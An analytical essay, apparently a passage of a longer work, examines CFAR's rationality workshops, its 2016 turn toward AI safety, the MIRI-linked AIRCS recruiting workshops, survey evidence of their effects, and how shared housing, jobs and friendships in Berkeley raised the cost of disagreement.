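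The 2013 LessWrong census, a survey of the site's readers, provides some broader evidence on social ties. In *Practical Benefits of Rationality*, Keys, posting as Dan, used it to look for what predicted how much people said they had gained from the rationality community and how often they picked up useful new techniques. Friendships with other LessWrong readers and attendance at a CFAR workshop were the strongest and most consistent predictors of both, ahead of anything people did online. The result for techniques is more interesting, because people with friends in a community will naturally say they benefit from it. Still, people who were already keen on self-improvement may have been more likely to make such friends and to pay for a workshop.

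### What changed a year later

CFAR's main study of its own effects followed people who attended workshops in 2014 and early 2015. About a week before their workshop, 196 participants, with an average age of 27, filled in a questionnaire. About a year later, 135 of them (69%) filled in another. Keys compared the answers and expressed each change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores were spread before the workshop. A rise of 0.3 would take someone from the middle of the original group to its 62nd percentile.

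| Selected measures | Change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Planning projects well and finishing them | 0.45 | Yes |
| Feeling that emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
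| A logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Satisfaction with friendships and social life | 0.11 | No |
| Social support | 0.11 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |

Most of the gains are small to moderate, and they concern mood and work more than reasoning. Keys tested four reasoning errors, giving each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards so that nobody saw it twice. On three of the four, the participants as a whole showed no detectable bias to begin with. The fourth was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. Of those asked before the workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% of those asked afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance.

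The study had no control group, because CFAR did not want to keep people who wished to attend away for a year. Keys instead checked whether participants would have improved anyway. Ordinary maturing is an unlikely explanation, because conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year at that age, and people who answered after fifteen months had gained no more than people who answered after six. It is harder to rule out that people sign up when their lives are going badly and would have recovered without help. Many had signed up months before the first questionnaire, so some of that recovery could have happened before it. Keys also asked five CFAR staff whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives. Their guesses averaged 0.4 on a scale from −10 to 10, and all five stressed how unsure they were.

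Almost everything in the table is also self-reported. The workshops taught people to plan for obstacles and to treat emotions as useful, and a year later CFAR asked them whether they did. Keys advised putting less weight on those answers for this reason, which weakens the two largest results. If none of the 61 people who didn't reply had changed, every effect would shrink to about 69% of its size. Keys also acknowledged that some people had presumably got worse and might be especially unlikely to reply.

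A randomised trial avoids some of these difficulties, and CFAR ran one in 2012, admitting 15 applicants at random and keeping 17 as controls. A year later, those admitted showed gains in emotional stability and in confidence that they could handle problems, but no visible rise in income, happiness or exercise. Keys warned that some of the positive results could be flukes, because there were so few people and so many questions.

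### Friendships and views about AI

The one-year study measured social support by asking participants how many people they had dealt with in the past week, how many they would confide in, and how many would give them a place to stay if they needed one. The combined score did not rise significantly, but the share of participants in a romantic relationship did, from 58% to 67%. Because the score only counted people, it would not show whether participants had replaced old friends with friends from CFAR. The questionnaire also asked about involvement in the rationality community, which could have shown whether people's circles had shifted towards it, but Keys did not report the answers.

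None of the outcome measures concerned AI. Keys wrote that CFAR also hoped to affect the accuracy of people's beliefs and their impact on the world, but that the study did not focus on either. In *Metrics and Milestones*, written for an Open Philanthropy grant, CFAR committed to tracking participants' satisfaction, personal effectiveness and reported changes of plan. Changes of plan come closest to a measure of belief, though a person's career and beliefs can change independently.

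The later alumni survey dealt mainly with such changes. In its impact report, CFAR (2017) counted 159 of its 894 alumni as having increased their expected impact. To qualify, a person had to be on a path CFAR considered valuable and substantially better than their old one, and CFAR had to have played a significant part in the change. Fifteen of the 159 had worked at or with MIRI, 28 were preparing for technical careers in AI safety, and 32 qualified mainly through donations. About half of all alumni did not answer the survey.

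Among those who qualified, 29% said they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of other respondents. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because taking a job at MIRI or CFAR, which were both in Berkeley, could count as greater impact. CFAR also acknowledged that people who were keen from the start might have been more likely both to move and to do valuable work. It concluded that many of its effects depended on its place in the rationality community and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some alumni had become friends with members of these communities they met at a workshop, and some had found jobs through them.

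CFAR also interviewed and profiled 22 of the alumni it thought were having the most impact. Twelve of them worked directly on AI safety. All twelve had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it had already been a major focus. This suggests that the workshop attracted people who already believed in AI risk more than it created the belief. It seems more often to have moved interested people towards a job than to have introduced them to the idea. But twelve successful specialists are a poor guide to the other participants, and some of the twelve may have known the argument beforehand without accepting it. To measure how the workshop changed belief, CFAR would have needed to ask all participants the same questions about AI before and after.

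Later surveys have not filled the gap. The unofficial LessWrong census of 2024 drew 279 responses, few from people who had attended a workshop. The census's organiser, commenting on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, doubted whether a survey could show if attendees were doing well because of CFAR's teaching or could afford to attend because they were already doing well.

### The dispute over the restart

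In 2025 Duncan Sabien alleged serious harm to a few participants, which averages can hide. He wrote beneath the announcement that he had directly observed certain CFAR staff putting their own aims, often unstated, ahead of participants' interests. He estimated that this had caused no problem for at least 95% of participants, but he believed that staff who saw an interesting use for one of the others might try to manoeuvre that person into it. AI was only one of the aims he had in mind.

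Sabien thought the setting made this worse. People at a workshop rethink their problems, goals and values for several days in an isolated place, among instructors who clearly outrank them. He had not dealt with CFAR since leaving and made no confident predictions about the new workshops, but several colleagues he trusted had left and some he distrusted were still there. He said that in June 2022 he had written to at least one of them advising against taking part in anything similar, and had received no reply.

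Salamon denied breaching any duty of care. She wrote that she had felt such a duty throughout, and that she had generally told participants when she had an agenda for them, such as recruiting them for AI safety. Someone replied that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than people who don't, and Salamon agreed that this might be true. A former colleague backed her account. He described tensions at AIRCS, the recruiting workshops run with MIRI, where staff had to support and assess participants at the same time, but he knew of no case in which staff had exploited or mistreated anyone.

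Salamon suspected that "a bunch of people" had suffered subtle damage to their skills, outlook and tastes that was hard for them or CFAR to notice. She also wrote that she had hurt people by trying to reason with parts of their minds that were not ready for outside pressure. Most of these people were not ordinary workshop participants. Some believed that their lives would not matter unless they kept working at CFAR, MIRI or a similar place, so they could not face losing a job that most people would have quit. She thought she had become better at avoiding this. Sabien answered that he had heard her give such assurances several times over the years and had suffered for trusting them.

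A commenter whom Salamon calls Tsvi wrote that CFAR had helped him and many others, but had also quite often damaged people's thinking because it did not treat newcomers as authors of the group's story. On this account, a participant could receive excellent personal care and still go home with conclusions they had no part in reaching. Salamon largely agreed, and said the restart had taken five years more or less because this problem was hard to fix. She wanted the new workshops to feel like a convention of hobbyists who bring their own ideas, and no longer wanted to run them in "emergency mode" about AI. Tsvi, by her account, remained mostly pessimistic.

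CFAR's staff had always had different reasons for working there. Leah, who taught there for a year, recalled that some of her colleagues clearly saw the job as their best way of reducing existential risk. She did not, and used to tell people she taught defensive driving for the brain. Instructors teaching the same class could therefore hope for different things from the participants.

Several alumni replied to the announcement with warm accounts. One, a former participant, mentor and full-time employee, described gaining self-confidence, practical sense and a greater willingness to disagree openly. Another said that his thinking had benefited a lot from time around the workshops and that most LessWrong readers would probably be glad they went. A third had enjoyed a workshop ten years earlier, and it had finally got them to study how to make AI more capable, which they had since come to think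 made disaster more likely. A workshop could therefore motivate someone without leading them to do the work that MIRI wanted done.

LessWrong readers can vote on whether they agree with a comment, and Sabien reported that 18 people had voted on his warning, for a total of −2. If each vote counted equally, eight people agreed and ten disagreed, but the site gives some votes more weight, so the real split may have been different. Sabien took the result to mean that nearly half the voters shared his concern, a split he thought one would expect if something regularly harmed a minority and left most people unharmed.

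The votes show that others shared his distrust. They don't measure how often people were harmed, because the voters were self-selected and could vote without having attended a workshop. Some may have been voting on Sabien's reliability, or on whether he should have posted a warning without details. Reports from satisfied alumni can't settle the matter either. If exactly 5% of participants had been badly treated, there would still be about a 60% chance that none of ten randomly chosen alumni had been. For the same reason, Sabien's claim is very hard to disprove.

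## Recruiting for AI safety through workshops

CFAR was helping MIRI find researchers well before it announced AI safety as its cause. A former staff member recalled in 2021 that from 2015 to 2018 most of CFAR's effort and teaching did not serve to steer people towards MIRI. But instructors at ordinary workshops watched for participants who might want to get involved with MIRI, and CFAR ran a few programmes for that purpose. One was the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a course for people who might do technical research on AI safety, which CFAR first ran for three weeks in July 2015. A reader commenting on *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* mentions two more events held before the end of 2016, a workshop for machine-learning researchers and another on AI safety strategy.

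### The change of mission

On 3 December 2016 Salamon made the priority official in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. CFAR would try to improve how people think, alone and in groups, "among the relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk". She explained that the staff cared a great deal about AI safety and believed that poor collective thinking held the field back more than any shortage of people willing to endorse it. Adding people who repeated a conclusion they could not derive would therefore help little. She hoped to attract students, researchers and managers in machine learning, effective altruists choosing a career, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works, even on a subject as confusing as AI safety.

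One heading in the announcement was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", meaning that CFAR wanted to make people's beliefs more accurate rather than spread a message to more people. A Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts. For a single event, it is the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. One reader pointed out that nobody should want to boost a Brier score, since lower scores are better. If the aim was accuracy, a participant who went home with a well-reasoned doubt about AI risk would count as a success.

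CFAR would keep running its general workshops, but its staff would give them less direct attention. Salamon said that CFAR valued having an independent rationality community and still needed the workshop fees for part of its budget.

### Objections and replies

One of the first critics thought AI safety was important but still had mixed feelings. This commenter feared "even stronger pressure to accept community consensus that AI safety is important" and thought people should work through the question for themselves. "Even stronger" implies that some pressure already existed, but the commenter gave no example. The commenter suggested having separate organisations for AI and for rationality in general, much as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell. Salamon doubted that there was enough money or staff for a good second organisation. She said her colleague Julia Galef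 was about to start a small project within CFAR that would take no position on AI.

One participant in that year's May workshop enjoyed it and had been willing to come partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate". This person was very sceptical of much of MIRI's work on AI and suspected that others were too. With its new mission, CFAR was more honest with such people, but it also gave them a reason to stay away, so future participants would meet fewer sceptics.

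Salamon replied to the critics on 12 December with *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*. She promised that CFAR would try to give participants all the information they would want, even if the staff thought it was likely to mislead them. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers whatever those thinkers believed, and let participants develop their own arguments in any direction. It would also avoid any method that would work less well if participants knew how it worked. This last promise is a practical test for distinguishing persuasion from manipulation, since a good argument works just as well when the listener knows why the speaker is making it.

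Salamon would not promise that CFAR would give every use of rationality equal weight, because it was too small. In a footnote she admitted that she had "goofed" with Galef and Val Smith, who had joined in 2012 intending to build an organisation that favoured no particular cause. She blamed poor planning and denied being devious. A commenter on the announcement suspected that AI had been the plan all along. The commenter was partly right, because Salamon had wanted CFAR to help with AI risk from the beginning. But Galef and Smith had wanted something else, so CFAR as a whole never had a single hidden purpose.

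The most detailed objection came from a lawyer who replied to the follow-up post. He worked on homelessness, had attended one of the 2011 minicamps, and gave CFAR a modest sum each year. He reasoned that if the staff worked almost entirely with people concerned about AI risk, and socialised with rationalists who mostly shared that concern, they would be strongly tempted to discover, promote and discuss only the methods of reasoning that supported it. Students would then learn the best tools for concluding that AI risk matters most, which might not be the best tools for thinking. Even perfectly honest staff would learn from only one kind of thinker. This would require no threats, only the kind of filtering described earlier, applied to methods as well as people.

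He also worried that nobody would notice a failure. A layperson can look up the average global temperature but can't check whether ten years of work have made AI safer. Experts could check, but CFAR proposed to train the experts, and he asked "how many of them will retain the capacity to accuse you of failure?" He supported special seminars for AI researchers but objected to CFAR devoting all of its effort to AI safety, up from roughly half, which he thought would on balance increase the risk from AI. He said he would probably stop donating. Another donor, who had long suspected CFAR of favouring certain causes, refused to give it any more money.

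Someone else objected that a workshop openly about AI might attract fewer people, since CFAR had drawn them to the Bay Area on the principle "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk". A supporter replied that a smaller turnout would be fine, or even an improvement, if those who came were more relevant to AI safety. In the earlier example of a group that loses doubters faster than believers, raising the share of believers among recruits from 70% to 90% would raise believers' eventual share of the group from about 90% to about 97%.

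Another reader asked whether people who knew a lot about AI were likely to be short of rationality. A defender of the new mission answered with a story the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells about himself. He and a team of experts were writing a textbook on judgment and guessed they would finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up, and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years. If an expert on overconfident planning could plan so badly, an expert on AI might reason badly about the consequences of AI. Another commenter, however, took the story as evidence that teaching rationality doesn't work.

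In the same discussion, the defender said it was easy to imagine AI researchers dismissing the danger because they did not want to admit that their work was dangerous. The sceptic replied that AI safety researchers could just as easily exaggerate the danger, since without it they would each be "a nobody working on a non-problem". Both motives are plausible, but neither is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

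The lawyer's main opponent argued that an openly dedicated group can achieve more. If everyone knows that everyone else is committed to AI safety, they can make plans that rely on one another, and a CFAR that claimed to favour no cause would make this harder. The argument is reasonable, and armies and political campaigns also rely on mutual commitment. But it also shows how doubting the danger could become difficult without anyone intending it, because other people's plans may fail if a member who has doubts leaves.

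### AIRCS, a workshop that was also an interview

The AIRCS workshops went further than anything CFAR had run before 2018. According to the former staff member quoted above, AIRCS began as a more or less independent project that sometimes used CFAR's logistical help, and it became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. MIRI, which needed staff for its research programmes, paid the direct expenses, and some of its researchers helped run the events.

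The colleague who defended Salamon in 2025 said that the website openly stated AIRCS's recruiting purpose, and that he believed all or most participants had passed a technical interview before they were invited. He described the workshop as a continuation of that interview, in which staff and participants assessed each other and the staff were also, to some extent, "enculturating the participants into MIRI/rationalist culture".

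Unlike most job interviews, the programme devoted about a quarter of its time to circling, a group exercise in which people describe what they feel about one another in the moment. Staff also helped participants with inner conflicts and philosophical confusions, and tried to do so on the participants' own terms. The former colleague remembered that it could feel callous to spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then decide fairly quickly, in a staff meeting, to reject them. He thought the staff had handled this well on the whole. He said most guests enjoyed themselves whether or not MIRI hired them, and those who did not enjoy themselves mainly felt they had wasted their time.

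His testimony is good evidence of what the staff intended and discussed, but weaker evidence of how participants felt, because people who hope for a job have reason to hide their discomfort from those who decide whether to hire them. He allowed for this, and asked anyone who knew of harm he had missed to tell him.

In October 2021 a commenter on LessWrong estimated that CFAR was "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI". Salamon, who was best placed to judge, replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. She said AIRCS had not resumed mainly because MIRI had discontinued the research programmes it had been hiring for, and less because of the pandemic. In another comment she wrote that in practice she used to work to help MIRI recruit, and mostly not to develop an art of rationality. Neither she nor the commenter said whether the 60% referred to money, staff time, the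 number of events or something else.

### Arthur Milchior's application

Arthur Milchior, an unsuccessful candidate, described the whole recruitment process in *AIRCS Workshop*, subtitled "How I failed to be recruited at MIRI". He had been a postdoctoral researcher in France, working on logic and automata theory, and had discovered MIRI through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. In February 2019 Yudkowsky shared a post in which Shlegeris, who handled recruitment at MIRI, urged effective altruist programmers to apply. Milchior was out of work and thought he should at least try.

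He passed an online quiz and then had two one-hour calls. During the first, he told the interviewer he was not convinced MIRI's work was important. He pointed out that MIRI raises money by persuading people that its work is important, so it would have reason to be persuasive whether or not that was true. The best argument he could see for the work's importance was that the founders had believed in it when there was no obvious money in it. He assumed this would end his application. Instead, MIRI gave him a technical interview and a two-day programming test, paying him more for two hours of the test than a French doctoral student earned in a day. It then flew him to California for AIRCS.

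About 20 guests stayed for five nights. Some knew the research literature well, and others had come out of curiosity. Most sessions lasted 70 minutes and took place in small groups. Many taught CFAR's usual techniques, and Milchior noticed a difficulty at once. The instructors asked him to work on a personal problem. His biggest problem was that he had no job, and the person helping him might have a say in whether he got one. He had the same difficulty with circling, which, as he understood it, required him to be as honest as possible about his feelings in front of people who might be judging him. Another guest asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI.

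The staff invited disagreement about AI itself. Shlegeris gave a talk comparing the computing power of today's machines with that of brains and of evolution, and asked the audience what was wrong with it. Milchior replied that one would have to simulate the environment as well as the brains. He actually thought the whole approach made no sense, because programs don't work by default and adding up processor speeds doesn't produce a working one. He kept this to himself, partly because it was hard to put into words and partly because "it probably would not have helped my recruitment either".

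Milchior was more open in private conversations. He accepted that a badly designed superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, and that even a 2% chance of everyone dying within a century would justify a hundred researchers spending their careers on the problem. He asked several staff members why they thought the chance was that high. One, who had followed machine learning closely, thought human-level AI was fewer than ten breakthroughs away. Another pointed to the speed of progress, and Milchior also heard that if AI stalled, people could reach the same result by simulating a brain. He answered that fast progress would not necessarily lead to human-level AI, and that the missing steps might take decades of basic research, which companies would not pay for and universities could no longer afford. He learned that he was far more pessimistic than the staff about the future of research in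 general.

During a trip to the beach, he told Shlegeris that it was hard to be at a workshop and a job interview at the same time. He said the workshop would be easier if he already knew he hadn't got the job, and quickly added that he was not asking. He later called this dishonest, because he did want to know but thought asking would hurt his chances. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to go ahead for now.

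Milchior had to guess why. He had contributed less than other guests, and he had said openly that he was not convinced the risk was high. A MIRI staff member had told him that his questions showed he didn't really understand the risks.

Shlegeris and Salamon both replied in comments beneath *AIRCS Workshop*. Shlegeris called Milchior "a really smart, good programmer" but said that Milchior had misinterpreted several of the remarks he reported. He also gave a different reason for the rejection. He had guessed before the workshop that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit immediately, but invited him as a gamble, and the workshop confirmed the guess. He thought "as honest as possible" was a poor description of circling. He agreed that the double role was awkward, wished he knew how to handle it better, and believed he did warn candidates about it. Milchior answered that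 he might have forgotten the warning, but that he didn't recall being told of the doubts about his background and would have liked to know.

Salamon added that AIRCS was not only for MIRI. Some people went on to other AI safety organisations, and others learned that the field did not suit them, which she also considered a good outcome. Milchior had also reported that she gave participants a rule against discussing the details of AI risk with anyone who had not asked, because some people panic. She replied that she had set no rule and had only described her own habit. She said she tried to answer people's questions without worrying much about which way the conversation would change their minds, and to let them take in a difficult subject at their own pace. She thanked him for describing what had distressed him. Milchior said that he had appreciated the workshop and did not want his post to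 read as a complaint.

### Persuasion or pressure?

Much of what Milchior describes looks like persuasion. MIRI knew of his doubts before it paid for his flight. Its staff gave him reasons, asked for his objections, and kept talking with him until he found out where they disagreed. He was still unconvinced when he left, and nobody seems to have been unkind to him about it.

Yet Milchior also held back his strongest objection to a talk, partly because he wanted the job. This is a small but clear case of someone conforming in what he said without changing his beliefs. Shlegeris had sincerely asked for criticism but did not hear the objection Milchior thought most important. If other candidates did the same, the staff would have heard fewer good objections than their guests had, and could have concluded in good faith that their arguments were holding up.

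The rejection is harder to interpret. An organisation that exists to prevent a danger can reasonably prefer people who believe in it, as a hospice can prefer people who believe in palliative care. If Shlegeris is right, the decision depended only on knowledge, not belief. But the staff member who remarked on Milchior's questions treated disagreement as a lack of understanding, and anyone who applied that standard could never recognise that someone had understood the argument and rejected it. Another commenter, who had attended CFAR's earlier workshop for machine-learning researchers, thought that Milchior had understood the arguments rather well and that MIRI was worse off for the rejection.

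A commenter called Ben doubted that agreement mattered much. He said that he chose colleagues for the way they thought and rarely cared whether they used slogans like "x-risk". He thought, for example, that Edward Kmett, a programmer well known for his work on the language Haskell, worked with MIRI mainly because of his own interests. Kmett then joined the discussion and said that he had been to eight or ten AIRCS workshops, partly to learn how to talk about AI safety with other programmers, and had been "internalizing MIRI's goals". He wrote that Nate Soares had given him so much freedom that no deliberate attempt to "leash me to his cause" could have worked better. This sounds like gratitude and shared interests, with no sign of fear. Like some of the converts in the earlier studies, Kmett gradually took on an organisation's aims after he started working with it.

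Milchior warned readers that the rejection had probably affected his account, but he also said he would have felt less free to describe the process if MIRI had hired him. People who kept an objection to themselves and got the job had more reason to stay quiet about it afterwards, so public accounts probably understate how often this happened. Ben thought the situation had affected Milchior more than it affects most guests, who manage to ignore it and enjoy themselves. But Ben had felt it himself at other Bay Area gatherings where people's hiring prospects were at stake, and he did not know what to do about it.

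### How many people came this way

CFAR's 2017 survey of its alumni gives the best available figures for the years before AIRCS. Among those who gave CFAR credit, 15 had worked at or with MIRI and 28 were preparing for technical careers in AI safety. Assuming no overlap, that is just under 5% of all alumni. The share would be nearly 10% if the half who didn't answer had gone into AI safety as often as the half who did, but people with a success to report were probably more likely to reply. Either way, the great majority of people who attended a CFAR workshop in those years did not become AI safety researchers.

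Even a few recruits could still matter because the field was so small. In the 2016 debate, a supporter pointed out that several CFAR alumni, including the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had helped set up the Future of Life Institute and organise its conference in Puerto Rico. That conference helped interest Elon Musk, who pledged $10 million to AI safety. AIRCS was more targeted than CFAR's general workshops. Its eight workshops in 2018 would have had room for about 160 people, at about 20 guests each, and most guests had already been screened for technical ability.

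All these figures depend on people's own estimates of what influenced them, and adding those estimates together can count the same recruit several times or not at all. Suppose a programmer joins MIRI after reading a blog, attending a workshop and talking to a friend. If all three were necessary, each can be fully credited with the recruit. If any one would have been enough, none can be, because the programmer would have joined without it. People also find it hard to say what they would have done otherwise. Even Jessica Taylor's careful estimate of 10% to 50% is wide, since ten recruits who gave the same answer would mean anywhere from one to five additional researchers.

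Even an accurate estimate of a workshop's influence would not show whether it came from persuasion, deference or conformity. To find out, a survey would also have to ask people why they held their beliefs and what they would expect to lose by changing their minds.

### What Salamon came to regret

Salamon has criticised this period more thoroughly than many of CFAR's opponents. She mainly regrets narrative syncing, which is spreading a shared story as if it were information. For example, a newcomer might ask which problems matter most and hear that everyone serious works on AI. If the speaker is reporting a conclusion, it makes sense to ask how they reached it, but the same question sounds rude if they are repeating what the group has agreed to say. A newcomer who mistakes the group's agreed answer for a reasoned conclusion will treat a custom as evidence about AI.

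In 2021 Salamon wrote that CFAR now took more care not to let her or anyone else speak for the others, or to "organize people into a common imagined narrative one must pretend to believe". This comes close to admitting a conformity that she had helped to bring about. But she was writing about how CFAR organised its own people, and she did not say that the narrative was about the danger from AI. It could equally have been about CFAR's plans and importance. She has also said that many groups have the same problem, and has distinguished it sharply from mistreating individuals, which she denies.

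She thinks urgency made things worse. Someone in "emergency mode" about AI, she says, concentrates so hard on the goal that they lose their "peripheral vision" and miss things that are important but hard to put into words. A vague feeling that the argument for AI risk is wrong somewhere would be one of those things. A person who believes there is little time left will find it hard to spend time on a doubt that nobody can yet state clearly.

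In 2022 she listed possible reasons why CFAR had not got farther in developing an art of rationality. She suggested that some participants may have wanted to learn the techniques to feel impressive, belong to the group or win a teacher's favour. She also had second thoughts about internal double crux, an exercise in which a person lets two conflicting parts of their mind argue until they agree. She guessed that in practice the more articulate part often overpowered the other, even when it was wrong. If so, a participant with an unexplained reluctance to work on AI could have argued themselves out of that reluctance with no pressure from anyone else. A reader who had learned the exercise objected that, as they remembered it, the instructors had explicitly taught people not to do this.

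Many of CFAR's supporters believed it wanted to "raise the sanity waterline", a phrase from Yudkowsky's circle for making the general public more rational, and one used those words when donating $100 in 2015. Salamon said the aim had been to train fairly small groups of people who might do a lot of good, for example in AI safety. She regretted not making this clearer, and did not think the vagueness was an accident, because people liked CFAR and gave it money when it sounded as though it would do everything.

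Others argued that AI safety and rationality training should never have shared a workshop. One compared the combination to mixing oxygen with hydrogen. Neither subject gives quick feedback, so neither could correct mistakes in the other, and Salamon had concluded that AI safety had failed to keep CFAR sufficiently in touch with reality. Another said that participants would struggle to practise resisting social pressure when most or all of the instructors had already made up their minds about the main example. Salamon still thought that the two subjects could help each other, because both involve working out how to get a thinking system to pursue the truth, and because people working on the nature of intelligence can sometimes tell whether they are making progress. But she added that the people involved must not start chasing power, persuasion or the appearance of success.

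Some readers thought Salamon was too hard on CFAR. One wrote that a workshop had permanently increased their sense of control over their own life. Another said that CFAR had got "quite far", except in its work on thinking in groups, and that its workshop was reasonably balanced and did most people good. This reader also asked how much of the trouble had come from CFAR and how much from its surroundings, such as the Berkeley rationalist scene, the AI safety community and the wider Bay Area, where people are unusually good at spreading ideas and raising money for them. Salamon agreed that CFAR had done some real good. If the surroundings were at fault, a better workshop would have done limited good for people who stayed in Berkeley afterwards.

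## Sharing houses, employers and friends

For people who moved to Berkeley after a CFAR workshop, housemates, colleagues and friends could turn out to be largely the same people.

### Why people shared houses

The most ordinary reason for sharing a house was the rent. A room in the three-bedroom house advertised on Ward Street, for example, came to just under $1,370 a month. Group houses also gave newcomers who had just left their friends in another city someone to eat with and talk to. Some houses had a further purpose, such as putting up recruits cheaply or letting people who worked on the same problem live together.

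Some people needed such a house more than others. According to Brennan, most members of the groups that went badly wrong were in a precarious position, such as being mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay for a place to sleep. Transgender people, whose families often cut them off, were especially common in these groups. People who can't go back to their parents have more to lose from a quarrel with their housemates.

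There are few published figures on how many members live this way. Most descriptions of daily life are about a handful of houses that became well known because they were early or because something went wrong in them.

### Benton House

Benton House, the first rationalist group house, existed to recruit talented young rationalists. One of its members, Mike Blume, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community, and he sincerely believed in its cause. He told Brennan that his mood and his ability to get things done improved greatly there. He would wake up tired and remind himself that "the lightcone" depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. (The word is community slang for the whole future of the observable universe.)

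People from Benton House and similar groups gave Brennan cheerful, practical answers about their daily lives. One had learned to drive and found a first programming job. Another had written LessWrong posts, started a novel, helped someone immigrate and once scrambled about thirty eggs in a wok. They played calibration games, which test whether, for example, the answers people give with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. They also had their own version of the television quiz *Family Feud*.

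Blume's belief in AI risk gave him a reason to look after himself, and he did so with his housemates. He also thought that nobody could live like that forever without burning out. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities, which Brennan describes as a common path for rationalists. He already believed in the cause when he arrived, so his story doesn't suggest that living in the house convinced him. He still believed in it after he left, but he had kept his ties to the community, so his case doesn't show what would have happened if he had cut them.

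One of Brennan's interviewees thought the early community had been kinder to people in Blume's position. In the interviewee's view, the first members learned useful skills, became independent and then "pulled the ladder up behind them", preferring the company of people whose lives were already in order. If so, anyone who offered help could easily exploit newcomers who were struggling. Brennan wasn't sure this was right, and thought the community now supported many such people and failed many others.

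### Berkeley as visitors and residents saw it

In 2017 and 2018 members argued on LessWrong about what the Berkeley community was like. A rationalist from Vancouver recalled that friends had spent several months in the Bay Area in 2013 and come back full of wonder. They persuaded others to attend CFAR workshops, and those people came back excited too. Then, one after another, they became depressed because nothing at home matched what they had left.

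Someone replied that the same slump followed workshops in Berkeley, and that the thriving community the Vancouver group imagined "does not exist" except at the workshops. Another participant said that people form intense friendships at any good workshop or summer camp and then go home, and that nobody knew how to prevent the disappointment. The Vancouver writer largely accepted the correction. Outsiders usually visited for workshops, reunions and conferences, so they saw Berkeley at its most exciting and mistook this for everyday life.

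The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raised the possibility that Berkeley's leading circle was using up the people and energy the community needed to renew itself. One person who replied questioned whether such a circle existed. Another said that a subgroup working on existential risk recruited from the rest of Berkeley, with some debilitating effects. This person would have put it differently from Mowshowitz but didn't think he was obviously wrong, and noted that work on existential risk and community life both needed capable people. A third wanted far more resources to go to existential risk, but complained that some well-meaning people had lost interest in everything else, which starved the community.

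According to the Vancouver writer, many people thought a rationalist should "level up" until an organisation working on existential risk would hire them. In such a community, someone who does other work may find people at parties less interested in them, but so would a firm believer in AI risk who lacked the skills to work on it. Attention and money in this exchange seem to have depended more on usefulness to the cause than on agreement with it. Nobody in the exchange described losing a friend over doubts about AI.

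### Two organisations and a lunch table

MIRI and CFAR had offices side by side for many years. Between them was a lunch table where people from both would eat and talk. Several people worked for both, including Salamon, and others moved from one to the other. Most MIRI employees had attended a CFAR workshop. Most had also had at least one debugging session with someone from CFAR, which for a while openly offered this as a service. (Debugging is the community's word for a conversation in which one person helps another find and fix a mental or emotional problem.)

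Duncan Sabien, who had worked for about three years at each organisation, gave this description in October 2021. He listed the links to argue that outsiders drew the wrong conclusion from them. He denied that typical employees of the two organisations often dealt with each other, that ideas fashionable in one were fashionable in the other, or that the two worked to a single plan. He described them as allies that helped each other when it was convenient, but expected different things of their staff and kept different things secret. He wrote that attending a CFAR workshop would not show someone what MIRI was like.

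A colleague from MIRI agreed with most of this, particularly how differently MIRI and CFAR were organised, but thought Sabien had overstated the separation. He said the lunch table alone nearly made it true that typical employees met often, and that MIRI researchers had tried circling at their own retreats more than once. Sabien replied that most MIRI staff almost never sat at that table, and that it had not existed during his first two years at CFAR. He estimated that circling made up 3% to 15% of the character of a CFAR staff retreat, and said the MIRI researchers' attempts were only slightly better evidence of overlap than both groups eating food. Someone else observed that circling would be much more surprising than food at a randomly chosen conference.

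Sabien's distinction matters when people use testimony about one organisation as evidence about the other. An employee unhappy with CFAR's methods could also find a different working culture at MIRI, as Sabien did. But two employers can have different cultures and still share a social circle. Another participant in the discussion agreed with Sabien and added that people should also consider the community around MIRI and CFAR, whose outlook both had helped to shape. Someone thinking of disagreeing in public may care less about whether the two held similar retreats than about whether news of a quarrel at one would reach friends at the other.

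### The price of a quarrel

People whose ties overlap can lose more in a single quarrel. Suppose that falling out with a group carries a 10% chance of ending every tie a person has to it. Someone who gets a job, a room and friends from one group then has a 10% chance of losing all of them in one quarrel. If they came from three separate groups, that person would have to fall out with all three to risk losing everything, and even then the chance would be one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

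The example assumes that everyone in the group takes the same side. In practice, people often stay friends with someone who has been fired, and a manager may be slower to fire a friend than a stranger. Still, one loss can lead to another without anyone intending it. A person without a salary can't pay the rent, and the people who could recommend them for another job may be friends of their last boss. The quarrel doesn't have to be about AI, either. When colleagues live together, an argument about the dishes can make work unpleasant.

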